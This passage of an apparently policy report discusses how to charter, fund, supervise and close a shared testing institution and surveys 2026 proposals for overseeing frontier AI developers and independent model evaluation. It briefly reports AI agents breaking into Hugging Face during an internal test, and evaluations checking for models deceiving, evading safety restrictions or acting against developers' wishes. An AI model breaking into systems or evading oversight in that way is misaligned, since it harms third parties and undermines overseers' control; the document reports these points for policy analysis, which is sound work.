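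A small institution may produce too little data to prove favouritism. Suppose a testing laboratory's largest payer passes eight of its ten tests in a year, while the other firms pass 18 of their 30. If the laboratory treated everyone alike, a gap at least this large in the payer's favour would appear more than a fifth of the time. The supervisor would learn more by asking outside experts to repeat some tests without knowing whose product they were examining.

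The supervisor should also check the board. Nguyen and colleagues describe concerns about "composition drift", in which directors who hold public seats develop new conflicts of interest. For example, a director may qualify as independent when appointed but later take consulting work from a member firm. Directors should therefore declare their interests every year.

### Ending the institution

A charter can set a sunset date, on which the institution closes unless the legislature renews the charter. Congress gave the first Bank of the United States a twenty-year charter in 1791 and refused to renew it in 1811, by a single vote in each chamber. A year later the country was at war with Britain, and the government struggled to borrow. Congress chartered the Second Bank in 1816. A sunset date forces legislators to decide, but they may do so at a bad time or for reasons unrelated to the institution's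 work.

A review clause is gentler than a sunset date, because it requires an inquiry but lets the institution continue unless the legislature acts. Legislators may, however, ignore the inquiry. The Federal Home Loan Banks have no sunset date, and in July 2026 Congress held its first hearing dedicated to them in fifteen years, according to *The First Congressional Hearing on the Federal Home Loan Banks* (Cornelissen and McCann, 2026).

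The laboratory's charter could combine the two by expiring after ten years, with an independent review due in the eighth. If the legislature had not voted on renewal by the deadline, the charter could continue for one more year, so that the laboratory would not close just because the legislature ran out of time.

Sunset dates work best when the institution has a task it can finish. The Resolution Trust Corporation, which dealt with failed savings institutions, closed at the end of 1995, a year earlier than first planned. The FDIC took over its remaining assets and many of its staff. Other institutions can keep operating after they no longer need government help, as SEMATECH did without federal money after 1996.

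The government can also sell an institution, or release it from its charter, once private companies can provide the service. Comsat passed to Lockheed Martin in this way. A 1996 law let Sallie Mae, a federally chartered student-loan company with private shareholders, move its business into an ordinary company and close the chartered one, which it did in 2004. Sallie Mae put enough safe assets into a trust to repay the old company's remaining bonds, so the new company did not inherit debts that investors had bought because of the implicit government guarantee.

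If the laboratory is still the only one of its kind, selling it could create a private monopoly. The charter should forbid a sale to any firm whose products the laboratory tests, and the buyer should not inherit the levy or any antitrust immunity. A merger with a stronger institution may be better than a sale. The struggling Seattle Home Loan Bank merged with its counterpart in Des Moines in 2015, and its members could then keep borrowing without a federal rescue.

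A charter should limit how long a conservator can run the institution before the legislature must decide whether to restore, sell or close it. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac were still in conservatorship in 2024, more than fifteen years after FHFA took control. They backed about half of outstanding US mortgage debt, so a mistake in releasing them could have disrupted the whole mortgage market.

The charter should also say who gets any money left when the laboratory closes. If the five firms could divide a $90 million reserve in proportion to their payments, the largest would receive $45 million. That would give it a reason to vote for closure, especially after a bad test result. The money could instead go to a successor or to the Treasury.

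Data can be more valuable than equipment and harder to transfer safely. When the genetic-testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in 2025, more than two dozen states sued to stop it from selling the data of about 15 million customers without their consent. The laboratory could publish its test methods and give confidential results to a successor with the same duty of secrecy, or to the supervising agency if there is no successor. It should delete firms' other secrets and have an outside auditor confirm the deletion.

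Skilled staff may leave as soon as they hear that the laboratory will close, while it still needs them to finish tests and organise the records. A bonus for staying until the last day would help, as would a guaranteed job offer from the successor. If departing staff must still wait a year before working on a competing product, the laboratory should set aside enough to pay them for that year, since they did not choose to leave.

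## What has been proposed for frontier AI developers

In June 2026 the American government imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's most capable models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and the company temporarily disabled them. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no established procedure. Hoping to avoid the same treatment, OpenAI at first offered GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reports that both companies thought the government had overreacted to the safety problems it found.

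By mid-July the heads of three developers had each picked an existing regulator to copy, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted an equivalent of the Federal Aviation Administration, a government agency that could block model releases from its first day. Sam Altman of OpenAI preferred the International Atomic Energy Agency. He proposed an American-led forum that would certify countries, companies and safety standards, and use access to frontier models and markets to enforce compliance. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind chose FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory organisation.

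Hassabis's plan comes closest to a mixed-ownership institution, and it led to the most activity. The plan and its successors differ in who would own the body, who would pay, who would write the rules, whether a firm could refuse to take part, and what would happen to a firm that failed.

### Hassabis's Standards Body

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (14 July 2026), Hassabis proposed that the United States create a Frontier AI Standards Body. The body would choose benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as "frontier-class". Its developer would share the model with the body up to 30 days before release. The body would test it for dangerous abilities in areas such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, attempts to get round its safety restrictions, and signs of deception. Federal agencies and national laboratories would help with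 tests relevant to national security.

Developers would take part voluntarily at first. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The rule could cover foreign models and open ones, which anyone can download. Models below the thresholds, such as those from most startups and universities, would be exempt.

Hassabis did not say who would own the body, but FINRA has no owners. Industry would provide most of the money, because the body would need a lot of computing power and would have to compete with developers for staff. In his essay, Hassabis asked for independent experts and open-source representatives on the board, and he told Axios that independent members should hold a majority.

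Developers would help write the first tests. Later the body would write its own and keep them secret, so that nobody could train a model to do well on the exact questions. This order makes sense while most of the expertise is inside the companies, but it gives developers the most influence over the tests during the period that determines whether testing becomes compulsory.

The 30-day review needs a firmer definition. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) describes it as "at least 30 days", but Hassabis wrote "up to 30 days". Under Hassabis's wording, a developer could hand over a model the day before release and still comply. A charter should set a minimum period and let the body extend it when a test gives a worrying result.

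Hassabis also left open who would decide that the tests were ready to become compulsory. Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher who runs the safety non-profit LawZero, accepted that there were practical reasons to start with a voluntary scheme but wanted a precise roadmap to a mandatory one. He also wanted independent auditors to check whether companies met the standards. A statute could set the roadmap by making the tests compulsory after, for example, 18 months, unless the supervising agency found them unreliable. Developers would then have a reason to help fix weak tests, since delay would no longer keep the scheme voluntary.

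The power to keep a model off the market is among the most severe an institution can have. Under the American cases on private regulators, a public agency would probably have to make any decision to block a model, or review it before it took effect. Hassabis mentions federal oversight in his essay but does not say whether a developer could appeal.

A review before release would also miss some dangers. Kahn points out that a government could develop a powerful model for its own military and never need access to the American market. Developers also run models internally before release. In July, during one of OpenAI's own tests, its agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and code. A body that examined models only in the month before release would have been too late to prevent this.

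Hassabis wanted the body to be able to coordinate a slowdown among developers if the risks became serious enough. This part of his plan is the most likely to violate antitrust law, unless Congress authorises it or a public agency orders the slowdown itself.

The plan won support from people who rarely agree. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed it. Altman and Elon Musk, who runs the AI developer xAI, both called it thoughtful. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who had generally opposed regulating the industry, thought it better than direct government regulation.

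### The Treasury's plan for a watchdog under the SEC

The Trump administration was already considering something similar. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a proposal for an independent AI regulator that would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), as FINRA does. The Claims Journal article, citing unnamed people familiar with the plan, said the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was reviewing it by 20 July. President Trump had not yet seen it.

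The Treasury's plan gave the financial industry a larger role than Hassabis's proposal did. Banks and other Wall Street firms were worried about AI-assisted cyberattacks, and the plan would have let them set safety standards jointly with AI developers. This could have made the rules stricter, because a bank that might be attacked has less reason than a developer to want an easy test. But banks know most about their own risks, and they would be poor judges of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

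Officials had not settled how to fund the regulator, which tests it would use or what the SEC would do. The SEC was an odd choice of supervisor, because its expertise is in securities and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had yet sold shares to the public. Kahn explains the choice by saying that only the SEC has explicit statutory authority to oversee self-regulatory organisations, but the Federal Trade Commission supervises the horse-racing authority under a separate statute. The SEC's authority over FINRA comes from a law about brokers, so Congress would have to pass a new law before the SEC could supervise a body with compulsory powers over AI developers.

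The administration tried to proceed by executive order instead. An order can direct federal agencies, but it can't create a new levy or force private companies to join a regulator. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that the draft order stalled for lack of support inside the administration. 李, in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, reports that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang had publicly opposed new AI regulation. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards before the government became more involved.

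In early August the administration introduced a voluntary process for evaluating new models. By mid-September it had not explained how the process worked, according to an AFP report in Le360, a Moroccan news outlet.

### The three companies' Standards Authority

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had been meeting since July to discuss a standards body, according to etnet's *Anthropic、OpenAI及Google擬合作成立AI產業安全標準機構* (2026). Altman said the leading developers should create one even if the government did not support it. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* reports that OpenAI confirmed the joint work on 15 September.

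On 24 September The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies planned to go ahead with the group without government oversight. They hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027 and had tentatively named it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. An aggregator site claimed in October that the authority had formally launched, but this was still unconfirmed in early December 2026, so it was safest to treat the authority as a plan.

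The authority would support outside testing of models before release and set rules for reporting safety incidents. It would specify how developers should carry out their voluntary commitments and accredit the people and firms that audit them. The companies had not decided whether the authority should run tests itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already does some testing, but several members of the working group doubted that it had the resources to test increasingly complex models.

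Accreditation may be the authority's most useful function. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme originally let companies assess themselves, and members improved no faster than non-members. An authority that accredits auditors could avoid this problem by also requiring developers to use them. It could also withhold accreditation from auditors that were too lenient, if it were willing to offend the developers that hired them.

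The reports do not specify who would own the authority or what enforcement powers it would have. Without public money or a levy, it would depend on its members and the fees it charged. It could expel a member or withdraw a certificate, but it could not fine a company that had never joined or stop that company from selling a model. If the three founders split the costs equally, any one of them could remove a third of the budget by leaving.

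In the Amsterdam experiment on shared costs, three volunteers usually refused to form an organisation without the fourth. The three AI companies seem willing to start without Meta or xAI. The companies may care less about fairness than the volunteers did, or the cost may be small compared with the advantage of writing the first standards.

The working group considered prominent people to lead the authority, including the former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice and Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who founded the AI evaluation non-profit METR. The group had not formally approached everyone on its list. A well-known chief executive could help the authority resist its members in public, but it would matter more who had the power to dismiss that person. If the three companies keep that power,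 the chief executive will have to consider how they will react to every critical report.

According to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), Musk proposed that competing developers examine one another's models before release, which would not require a new institution. This would use the industry's best experts, but they would learn their rivals' secrets and have a reason to delay their rivals' products. A shared institution with its own staff would reduce both risks.

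### The White House Accord

On 29 September Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary agreement with President Trump. The White House called it a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Each company agreed to monitor its models' capabilities, assign an internal team to check its safety controls, hire an independent external auditor and make a board committee responsible for the whole process.

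The newsletter article *Incumbent Advantage* notes that the Accord is only 308 words long, uses "should" throughout and names no auditors. The Accord contains no deadlines or penalties. The article argues that every signatory already had safety teams, outside evaluators and board oversight, so the Accord demanded less than several of them had publicly requested that month.

The administration's AI task force met the signatories of the AI accord on 3 December and added a schedule, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* gives. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, attended.

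| Date | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for internal controls, including controls to stop models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for those controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

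A company that misses these dates faces no penalty (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). The dates still make the Accord easier to check, because outsiders can find out whether a company has hired an auditor much more easily than whether it "should" have done more to monitor its models.

Each company chooses and pays its own auditor, which creates the same conflict of interest that credit rating agencies have. The six auditors may also use different methods, so clean reports on different companies would be hard to compare. The three companies' authority could reduce this problem if it accredited auditors and gave them a common standard, but it would still supervise auditors on behalf of the companies they audit.

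### Several licensed bodies instead of one

FINRA has a near-monopoly, and so would most institutions modelled on it. Other proposals would have several private regulators compete under government licences. *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, describes one such system. The government would set the required results, such as a maximum rate for a certain kind of accident. Private regulators would develop their own ways to achieve those results, and the government would license the ones whose methods worked. Each AI developer would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator but could choose which one.

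Competition could lead regulators to find cheaper and better tests, which a legislature would be too slow to write into law, but regulators could also compete by being lenient. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent this by checking regulators' results and withdrawing their licences. That works best for harms that happen often enough to measure. If the aim is to prevent a catastrophe that has never happened, a careless regulator and a careful one may have identical records for years.

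The way the government pays regulators could also weaken them. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses a mathematical model of competing firms and regulators to compare two payment schemes. The first pays a regulator a bounty for each unsafe developer it catches, and the second pays it unless it misses something it should have found. Under the bounty, developers learn to behave safely when regulators are watchful, so regulators earn few bounties and have less reason to improve their methods. The second scheme pays regulators even when every developer is safe. But the government can withhold payment only if it sometimes repeats the regulators' tests, so it would still need its own technical experts.

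Dean Ball, a policy writer who worked briefly in the Trump White House, proposes a voluntary system in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Government would authorise private bodies to certify developers, and certified developers would gain protection from lawsuits over harm that customers caused by misusing their models. This protection would give firms a selective incentive to join, much as a trade association offers cheap insurance to its members.

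That incentive depends on how much a developer fears being sued. A large company with substantial assets might value the protection highly, while a startup with little to lose might not seek certification. The protection would also leave some people harmed by a certified model unable to recover damages from its developer. That would be reasonable only if certification prevented more harm than it left uncompensated. A legislature could reduce those uncompensated losses by requiring certified developers to pay into a compensation fund.

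California's legislature considered a similar bargain in 2025. As first introduced, Senate Bill 813 would have let the state's attorney general designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations". A developer certified by one of them could have used the certificate as a defence in some lawsuits over injury or property damage. The bill did not pass that year. The state did enact Senate Bill 53, which requires large frontier developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. An earlier draft would also have required annual independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement.

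The VET AI Act, a more cautious proposal first introduced in Congress in 2024, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, write voluntary guidelines for outside evaluators of AI systems. A later law requiring audits could then build on a public definition of a competent auditor. Without one, Congress might adopt whatever definition the industry had written.

Licensing several bodies would cost more if each needed its own facilities. If a testing laboratory had a fixed cost of $120 million a year, three licensed bodies with their own laboratories would spend $360 million a year. The bodies could instead share a laboratory and compete on how they interpret its results. Hadfield's and Ball's designs are therefore compatible with a single shared facility, as long as no licensed body controls it.

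### Which proposals are mixed-ownership institutions

The table compares the plans. "Unsettled" means that the proposers had not publicly decided.

| Proposal | Who owns it? | Who pays? | Who writes the rules? | Can a firm refuse? | What happens to a firm that fails? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's Standards Body | Nobody, if it follows FINRA | Mostly industry | The body, under federal oversight | Yes at first; later only by staying out of the US market | Nothing specified at first; later it can't deploy the model in the US |
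| Treasury plan | Unsettled | Unsettled | The regulator, with developers and financial firms, under the SEC | Unsettled | Unsettled |
| Three companies' authority | Unsettled, but with no government role | Probably its members | The authority | Yes | Unsettled |
| White House Accord | There is nothing to own | Each signatory pays for its own controls and auditor | Each signatory, within a four-part outline | Yes | No penalty |
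| Hadfield and Clark's regulatory markets | Each regulator's private owners | Developers, as customers | Government sets the results; regulators choose the methods | No, but it can choose its regulator | Depends on the powers in the licence |
| Ball's certification | Private bodies | Unsettled | The certifying bodies, under government authorisation | Yes | It gets no protection from lawsuits |

The body Hassabis proposes would become a mixed-ownership institution once a statute set its purpose and powers, because it would operate with private money under public rules. The Treasury's proposed body would become one too if industry paid for it. Both would also be self-regulatory organisations.

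The three companies' authority is only an industry body. The White House Accord is a set of promises and creates no institution. Hadfield's and Ball's regulators would be private bodies working under licence or authorisation. Government would set conditions for their work but, unlike when it grants a charter, would not create each body or decide who controls it.

A government could still turn the three companies' authority into a mixed-ownership institution later. It would need to give a public agency power over the authority's rules and give control of its board to people the developers do not choose. The founders might accept this in return for a levy on firms that had stayed out. But by then they might be used to controlling the authority, which is a reason to agree on the conversion terms before it opens.

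### The charge of a cartel

In September, Aidan Gomez of Cohere accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agreed that AI needs guardrails but asked "who gets to participate and whose interests the rules are protecting". BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that Cohere, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Paris call for AI safety and security in November, promising to allow some independent testing. Cohere's signature supports his claim to favour guardrails.

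The three companies' authority is the plan most open to Gomez's objection. It would set the benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation. Meta and many open-source developers are not expected to be in the first group, but the standards its founders write could later apply to them. Rules that suit the founders may be expensive for other developers. For example, a fixed audit cost of $10 million would be 0.02 per cent of revenue for a firm with $50 billion in sales, but 5 per cent for one with $200 million.

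Hassabis's plan answers part of the objection by exempting models below the frontier and giving independent members a majority on the board. But the exemption would protect a small developer only until its models improved, and the body could lower the threshold at any time. A public agency should have to approve the benchmarks and any change to them. Fees should also rise with revenue, so that a young company that crosses the threshold does not get the same bill as Google.

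Sacks also warned of a cartel in September, after Amodei had called for an industry-wide slowdown. He said each company should act alone, even if only one slowed down. A company can take some safety measures alone. Anthropic, for example, promised to give outside evaluators permanent access without waiting for its rivals. But a company that slows down alone may lose customers to those that don't, so Sacks's advice is much less convincing for measures that delay a product.

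In a report in Le360, AFP goes further than Gomez and claims that the industry would need a law to create its own watchdog without risking an antitrust case. Companies would need a law to slow down jointly without that risk, but they can already write technical standards without one.

### Lessons from financial self-regulation

In September 2026, Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, looked for lessons about AI in financial self-regulation in a piece for the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank. The record of FINRA, the US brokers' self-regulator, gives critics of an AI equivalent many reasons for concern. Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of favouring the brokers that fund it over the investors it should protect. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, says its fines are so low that some large brokers would rather pay one occasionally than spend what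 it takes to comply.

FINRA has also been slow to use at least one of its powers. In the first year that it could label high-risk brokers as "restricted", it did not label any firm. SLCG Economic Consulting looked at public records of complaints and disciplinary cases and found at least 13 firms that it thought deserved the label. SLCG has an interest in finding bad brokers because it advises law firms on securities disputes, and FINRA may have known things that were not in the public records. Even so, it is hard to explain why FINRA labeled no firms if the label was meant to warn investors.

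An AI watchdog would depend more on each of its members than FINRA does. FINRA oversees thousands of firms, so losing almost any one of them would do it little harm, and a broker that leaves has to stop dealing with the public. A body with five or six members could lose a large share of its income and expertise when one left. Copying FINRA's board and rule-making procedures would not make the watchdog as independent as FINRA unless it also had compulsory membership or a large reserve.

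Defenders of self-regulation can reply that a government agency might do worse. CAISI, the obvious public alternative, lost its director in July 2026 after about three months. The administration had already replaced its first choice for the job because he had once worked for Anthropic. An industry-funded body could pay more and would be less exposed to disputes within an administration. These are good reasons to let industry pay for the technical staff, but not to let it choose the penalties. FINRA's low fines are partly a failure of supervision, because the SEC can already rewrite FINRA's rules. An AI statute could set minimum penalties.

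### Whether a voluntary body would displace law

Senator Bernie Sanders objected that voluntary industry standards are no substitute for the binding international rules the danger calls for. A voluntary body could make binding rules less likely, because legislators who want to avoid a difficult vote could say the industry was already dealing with the problem. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum, an earlier safety group founded by Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, said that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public concern by creating a new organisation. The Accord gives this fear some support, because several of its signatories had spent September asking for binding federal rules and then signed a document without any.

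Supporters of a voluntary body can reply that it is not displacing a law that was about to pass. Congress had made little progress on AI before the November elections, and the executive order had stalled. Voluntary testing would at least show which tests work, and Congress could then require those. The Accord says that its measures "may make sense to codify" over time.

Private standards sometimes become law, as the National Electrical Code did. The code's legal force gave the steel companies a reason to pack the vote on plastic tubing. A legislature that adopts the AI industry's standards should therefore hold its own hearings on them and listen to the developers who were left out.

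Congress could also reduce the risk of displacement by passing a short statute before the voluntary body has proved itself. The statute could require independent testing from a fixed date and let the supervising agency choose the standards when that date arrived. The agency could adopt the industry's tests if they were good. Developers would have to submit to testing even if those tests were weak or the authority had never opened, so they would gain nothing by letting the voluntary effort fail.

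## Building a shared facility for testing AI models

A law that requires independent testing will achieve little unless somebody has the staff, computers and tests to carry it out. An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. An evaluator might ask a model thousands of chemistry questions, tell it to break into a practice computer network, or search the records of its work inside the company that built it. Frontier developers run many evaluations themselves, and outsiders run others, usually on terms the developer sets.

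### What developers could share

Hassabis wanted secret tests so that nobody could train a model on the questions. A developer can hide its questions from the public but not from its own engineers, so a neutral body can keep tests secret more reliably. NIST, the federal standards agency, launched a voluntary service of this kind in July 2026. Kelley (2026) reports in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that the service grades models on data that only NIST holds. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, the agency warned that its first few datasets could not predict how a model would perform in all real-world uses.

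Developers could also share secure computers, which would help when developers and evaluators don't trust each other. Running a test on the developer's machines lets the developer record the secret questions, while running it on the evaluator's machines gives the evaluator a model file that may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars to produce. A shared laboratory could run the model and the test on sealed machines from which neither side can copy anything.

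Human baselines are records of how well and how quickly skilled people do the same tasks as the model. If the laboratory wanted baselines for 50 tasks that each take 16 hours, and paid five specialists $150 an hour to attempt each one, it would spend $600,000. A frontier developer could easily afford that, but once one firm publishes its baselines, the others can use them for free. Someone would also still have to recruit enough specialists for 250 attempts.

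Common reporting formats would let readers compare results from different companies. They take little work to write, but each developer would prefer a format that makes its own models look good. Specialist staff are harder to share because a biologist can test only one model at a time. Sharing still helps a small developer that needs a biologist for a month but can't keep one busy all year.

| What firms could share | Do they under-supply it now? | Could the operator shut out non-payers? |
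|---|---|---|
| Secret test sets | Yes, because few neutral bodies hold them | Yes, by refusing to test their models |
| Secure computers | Firms have their own, but neutral ones are scarce | Yes |
| Human baselines | Yes, especially for long tasks | Not after publication |
| Specialist staff | Yes, outside the developers | Yes |
| Reporting formats | Yes, because firms disagree about them | No |

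A levy lets the laboratory test every frontier model. The expensive items are all club goods, so fees could in principle cover them, but a firm that didn't pay the fees would release its model untested, and the public would bear much of the risk.

### Gaps and errors in current tests

METR, the AI evaluation non-profit, estimates the length of task at which a model fails half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs to do it. In December 2025 it put the figure for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the upper end of the estimate was more than 20 hours, which METR attributed to limited data. Models have improved since, and METR now considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable. Only 5 of its 228 tasks take a person that long, so a single lucky success raises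 a model's pass rate on those tasks by 20 percentage points.

Other tests contained mistakes. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found errors in 42 per cent of the problems in FrontierMath, its own set of difficult mathematics questions, and published a corrected version in June 2026. OpenAI withdrew its support for two coding benchmarks. In one of them, SWE-bench Verified, it found that models had seen some of the problems during training. It also audited 138 of the benchmark's problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4 per cent had faulty checks that rejected correct answers.

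Epoch and OpenAI found and announced these faults although no law required it, but developers had already been competing on the scores. A laboratory with permanent staff could check each test before using it and would probably catch some errors sooner.

Even with better checking, no one will know how a model will behave outside the test. Alex Mallen of the non-profit Redwood Research calls predicting this "very difficult" in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford, adds that evaluations are becoming less accurate as AI systems become more complex. A shared laboratory could pay for research on the problem, but it would start with much the same weak methods that everyone else uses.

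### Who tests models now

The American government tests AI models through CAISI, which the Commerce Department recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to let it test their models before release. Developers often send it versions with reduced safety restrictions so that testers can look for dangerous abilities, such as helping to make a biological weapon. The centre had completed more than 40 evaluations when The Next Web described these arrangements in *Five AI labs now let the US government test their models*. Any of the companies can withdraw at any time, and the centre cannot demand a model or block its release.

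CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The Next Web reports that CAISI has fewer than 200 staff. The number is probably far lower, because $10 million split among 200 people would be only $50,000 each, with nothing left for computers.

By November 2026 the centre had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its findings. Former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* describes a reported plan to move three senior officials there, which a White House official justified by citing poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Being closer to the President might bring the centre more money and attention, but would also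 make an embarrassing result easier to suppress. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that in June a House committee passed a bill to establish the centre in law and authorise its funding.

The UK AI Security Institute has roughly $80 million a year, if the American comparison is right. It too depends on developers' consent, because Parliament has not given it the power to demand a model. The UK and US institutes published their first joint evaluation, of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in November 2024.

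METR has come closest to running a shared evaluation. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk that AI agents inside four companies would act against their developers' wishes. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw text the models write while working through a problem. METR said that, apart from exceptions it identified, the companies had not made it leave out anything important to its conclusions. Four rivals accepted the same evaluator in the same month without a charter or levy. A designer should want to see this kind of pilot before asking for either.

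In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and roughly the access its own risk assessors have. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture remain off limits. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly question a redaction. Other evaluators get less; SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing Anthropic's work on biological and chemical weapons, needs approval to publish.

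A month later, OpenAI named four outside assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR will examine the company's largest training run of one kind. Transluce, another non-profit, has six weeks to review OpenAI's internal tests of model behaviour, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

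The fourth assessor, Apollo Research, will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI chooses which employees they may interview and can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo finds separate evidence. But OpenAI can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can say publicly when OpenAI has refused to confirm a statement.

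Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that these terms fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, points out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages. In HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that it expects to deepen the arrangements, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. The critics are right about the pledge, but OpenAI's point about missing standards shows how a shared institution could help, by writing one set of access terms for every developer.

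Commercial contractors also write and run tests. Anthropic is working with Faculty, an AI business that Accenture owns. In February 2025 the American institute authorised Scale AI, a data company, as its first outside evaluator. A developer could test its model once with Scale and then choose whether to share the results with governments (FedScoop, *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*). Meta, which develops frontier models itself, bought 49 per cent of Scale later that year. In October 2026 Scale released a test of chemistry risks in frontier models that it had built with CAISSI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

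| Evaluator | Access in late 2026 | Money | Power over a developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | Models before release, by voluntary agreement | $10 million a year from the US government | Can't demand a model or block its release |
| UK AI Security Institute | Models before release, by voluntary agreement | Roughly $80 million a year from the British government | Can't demand a model or block its release |
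| METR, Apollo Research and Transluce | Whatever each developer agrees to, from six weeks inside the company upwards | No guaranteed public funding | Can publish, within agreed limits |
| Contractors such as Faculty and Scale | Whatever the contract allows | Clients' fees | None beyond the contract |

### Two designs for independent testing

Nguyen and colleagues, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, propose separating three jobs that Demis Hassabis's plan gives to one body. One organisation would define what "safe" and "tested" mean, without funding from AI companies. Developers would pay for shared testing tools, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering group that builds benchmarks. Research institutions with a record of public service would then evaluate the models. Nguyen and colleagues suggest pairing RAND, which has long experience of classified research, with the Center for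 Democracy & Technology, which works on civil rights.

The separation prevents a developer from paying the people who decide what counts as a pass. But the companies that pay for the tools will still influence which ones exist, and a tool built to measure hacking will miss deception. The standards organisation should therefore decide what the tools must measure before developers fund them. Nguyen and colleagues also don't make clear who would pay evaluators' salaries, which are likely to cost much more than the standards.

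*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) deals more directly with who chooses the evaluator. It proposes a federal body that would accredit auditing firms, collect fees from developers and assign an auditor to each job. The closest model is the audit of public companies, where an independent board supervises the auditors. But public companies choose their own auditors, which AI developers would not do under this plan.

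The clearinghouse would depend on developers' goodwill because its fees are optional. A developer that disliked its auditor could stop paying, so the assignment rule works best if there is a penalty for leaving. Congress could create one by barring federal agencies from buying models that an assigned auditor had not examined.

An earlier Tech Policy Press article, *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI*, proposes pooling money in an independently managed fund, partly to reduce antitrust concerns. It also proposes minimum standards for assessors, including a record of testing and strong internal security.

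A mixed-ownership laboratory could own the machines, secret tests and baselines. Its charter would require every frontier developer to pay and to provide access. A separate, publicly funded panel would set the standards, and the supervising agency would assign outside evaluators to check the laboratory's work.

### One model from submission to publication

Suppose one of the laboratory's five firms wants to release a new model in about two months. In the first week, it gives the laboratory the version it plans to sell and another with the safeguards removed, so that testers can see what someone who defeated the safeguards could do. It also provides its own test results and a list of anything the model did wrong during internal use.

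The laboratory calculates a digital fingerprint of each version, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. It can later compare this code with the fingerprint of the model on sale. A lottery selects twelve staff members who have no recent ties to the firm.

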